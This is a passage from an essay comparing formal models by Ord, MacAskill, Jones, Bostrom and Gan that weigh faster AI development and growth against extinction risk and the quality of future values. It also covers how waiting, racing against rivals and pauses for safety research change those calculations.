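In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains why the two kinds of benefit differ so much in size. He draws a curve of the value humanity produces each year, from now until its end. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, and he works out how much a slight shift or stretch of the curve changes that area.

In the table, v₀ is the value produced per year now, v_τ the value per year at the end, v̄ the average, and τ the number of years humanity lasts.

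| Change | Effect on the curve | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement, end date fixed | Every stage comes δt years sooner | (v_τ − v₀)δt |
| Advancement, end comes sooner too | Every stage, including the last, comes δt years sooner | −v₀δt |
| Speed-up, end date fixed | Progress runs γ times as fast | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount δv | τδv |
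| Enhancement | Every year is γ times as good | (γ − 1)v̄τ |

Suppose the world produces 1 unit of value a year now, soon rises to 1,000, and stays there until it ends a million years from now, for a total of about a billion. Reaching every stage ten years sooner adds about 10,000 units, because it replaces ten years at today's level with ten at the later one. Making every year 1% better adds 10 million. If faster progress also brings the end forward by ten years, perhaps because a dangerous invention arrives sooner, the world loses 10 units.

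Value fidelity works like an enhancement, because it determines how much good each year's resources do. Larger growth would also be an enhancement if it permanently raised what civilisation could produce, and it could then make up for worse values. But Ord asks whether each such improvement would have happened eventually anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first probably only made it happen sooner. Most of the capacity that AI offers also seems likely to be reached eventually anyway, since the physical limits will be nearly the same in a century.

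Correcting a moral mistake now also only saves some time if people would have corrected it later anyway. Ord thinks improvements in values are most likely to be permanent if they come just before values become locked in. So a civilisation loses fairly little by growing quickly with imperfect values if it can still change them, but it could lose a great deal if they are about to become permanent.

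His framework adds up value over time, so it can't represent the moral view that all of humanity's future together has diminishing value.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill uses a simpler formula: the expected value of the future is *Surviving* times *Flourishing*. Surviving is the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future would be if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of the best feasible future. He puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%.

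At exactly 80% and 10%, an extra percentage point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival. He adds that a world that only just escapes disaster is probably badly coordinated, so saving it may be worth less than average. He still considers the two kinds of work roughly equal priorities, because nobody knows how easy it is to improve flourishing.

The formula multiplies the chance of survival by flourishing and doesn't include speed, so faster growth helps only if it raises one of those two factors. A trade that lowered flourishing from 10% to 8% would do as much damage as a fall in the chance of survival from 80% to 64%.

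The formula's result also depends on whether we count an AI takeover as a failure to survive. MacAskill does, and gives it a value near zero. Someone who accepts Christiano's guess that unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the value would have to count a takeover as a survivable but disappointing future. The danger from haste would then be smaller, though still large.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

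These arguments give most weight to people who don't exist yet. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts instead from how people value their own lives and consumption. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point 10% growth only just makes up for a 1% risk of death. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio today is roughly six.

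How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% cumulative risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on, for either value of γ.

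In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. He also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and another that doubles life expectancy.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
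|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If utility has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk. Longer life justifies much more, because the gain, like the potential loss, is years of life. Caring more about the future can strengthen either conclusion. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. The 91% figure comes partly from permanently faster population growth. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

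Jones's model has no term for changed values. If AIs kept everyone rich and healthy but filled other galaxies with something worthless, that would count as a complete success in his model. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree.

He also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. An error in the original code produced solutions that were only locally optimal. After a correction in August 2025, pausing is sometimes optimal in the model.

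### The case for speed from people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at the question only from the point of view of people who already exist. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it now raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

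The 97% limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, and it assumes that every year of life is equally valuable. At a 96% risk, expected life rises from 40 years to 56, but nearly everyone who took that gamble would die. Bostrom notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He therefore adds diminishing returns to long life and the option of waiting while safety improves.

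Waiting is often worthwhile, though usually not for long. In the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice in both cases is to launch at once, because people would mostly die waiting for small improvements. Very fast safety progress also shortens the wait because the risk soon becomes small.

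Bostrom expects safety work to advance fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He also notes that a pause could backfire if work moves to less scrupulous countries, enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, or a temporary ban becomes permanent.

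The old, the sick and the very poor have less time to wait and less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch. This is the most persuasive argument for speed. If a healthy thirty-year-old recommends several decades of caution, most of the harm from the delay would fall on other people.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. Critics in the paper's forum discussion similarly said that existing people care about their children's world and don't want humanity to end. Häggström also thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

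Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the narrow view is the whole of ethics. He wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated view implies, and he thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the results can't settle what everyone should do, because they show only how much delay harms one legitimate interest.

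Another commenter objected that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If 1,400 years of misery would be as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, each percentage point of risk of such a life would count as much as two points of risk of death. Accepting worse values could therefore harm people now alive as well as their descendants. Anyone who expects to live another thousand years also has a selfish reason to care which values prevail.

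Critics also asked why people should have to rely on superintelligence for longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable. This would give people much of what they want from developing superintelligence quickly, without committing the rest of the universe to anyone's values.

### A worked choice

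Suppose moving fast would certainly produce a civilisation with a fidelity of 0.1, meaning that it achieves a tenth of what its resources could achieve by the judge's values. Waiting would produce one with a fidelity of 0.3, but with a 10% chance that it never arises, which we count as zero. If the resources are the same either way, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is 2.7 times that of moving fast.

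Moving fast becomes better only when the chance that waiting fails exceeds 1 − 0.1/0.3, or about 67%. The stars lost during the wait hardly matter. At a 10% chance of failure, waiting would have to lose 63% of all reachable resources before moving fast became better, and the expansion of the universe would take more than four billion years to cause that loss. Larger growth could justify moving fast if it permanently gave the civilisation more than 2.7 times the resources it would have after waiting.

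We can also compare yearly rates. Bostrom describes Binder's (2021) finding that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background rate of risk. Applied to values, this means waiting as long as the yearly percentage growth in fidelity exceeds the annual chance of losing everything. Tripling fidelity over 30 years takes growth of about 3.7% a year, so the wait is worthwhile if the annual risk is lower than that.

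Bounded values can reverse the result. The table uses the function x/(1 + x) again, where x is fidelity times resources and the present world's resources count as 1.

| Judge's values | Resources | Score for moving fast | Score for waiting | Failure risk that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | any | 0.10 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Bounded | 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Bounded | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 33% |
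| Bounded | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.7% |

In the last row, even a poor use of such large resources comes close to the ceiling, so the judge has almost nothing to gain by waiting and a great deal to lose. Even if failure left us with a modest but faithful civilisation instead of nothing, that judge could tolerate a failure risk of only about 1.3%. A judge whose values level off early therefore has reason to rush only when rushing is the safer option.

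For someone who cares only about people now alive, the length of the wait matters more than how faithfully the future preserves our values. On Bostrom's figures, about 2.5% of these people die each year, so only 47% would be left after 30 years. If both futures treated them equally well, moving fast would give each person an expected 1,400 years of life, and waiting would give about 620. Moving fast would be better for them even if waiting carried no risk of failure.

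But if fidelity also determined how good those long lives were, waiting would make them three times as good. The expected benefit of waiting would be 0.47 × 0.9 × 3, or about 1.3 times that of moving fast, before counting the years spent waiting. A delay of up to about 40 years would be worthwhile. Present people's interests therefore favour haste only if most of the harm from worse values would fall on something other than their own lives.

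This assumes that waiting improves values, which Hanson would doubt because human values will also drift. If waiting were equally likely to produce a fidelity of 0.3 or 0.05, it would score about 0.16 after allowing for the 10% chance of failure, which is still better than 0.1 but by a much smaller margin.

### Rivals who do not wait

If a civilisation waits, a rival may make the choice first. Suppose moving fast would certainly beat the rival, while waiting would give it some chance of getting there first. If the rival's future would be worthless to us, we should move fast only when that chance exceeds 63%. If it would be as bad as our own rushed future would be good, with a fidelity of −0.1, the threshold falls to 46%. But if the rival's rushed future would be about as good as ours, we lose nothing by waiting, because the worst outcome is roughly what we would get by rushing.

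The case for racing therefore depends on how much worse the rival's values are, which is easy to exaggerate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should reach superintelligence first, partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule, and then oversee an international safety regime. The paper accepts that his fear of totalitarian rule was reasonable, but argues that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and that he assumed China wouldn't start a preventive war. He also assumed that the United States would still want a safety regime after winning. If any of these assumptions fails, the outcome may be little better than the one the United States raced to prevent.

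The people who decide may also have different interests from the people affected. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then encourage some of them to launch sooner, so total risk might not fall.

A lead over rivals helps only if people know how to use the time it provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI lab that could pause for about a year before a rival caught up. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a fixed ceiling. Without protection, the most advanced system would pose a risk 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. At the estimated pace, that would take about 17 months with all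 the lab's computing power devoted to safety.

Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the lab has 30 months in total. It can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as estimated. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the regulator has to set the rules before finding out.

In one of Gan's plans, the lab works only on safety at first and then does the development it would otherwise have done at full speed. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's wait it can do this with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for a version of this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

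Those figures come from one calibrated scenario, which models the rival only as a deadline. They also concern control of AI rather than the quality of anyone's values. A year might be enough to make an AI obey its developers, but it is a very short time for people to work out what they should ask it to do.
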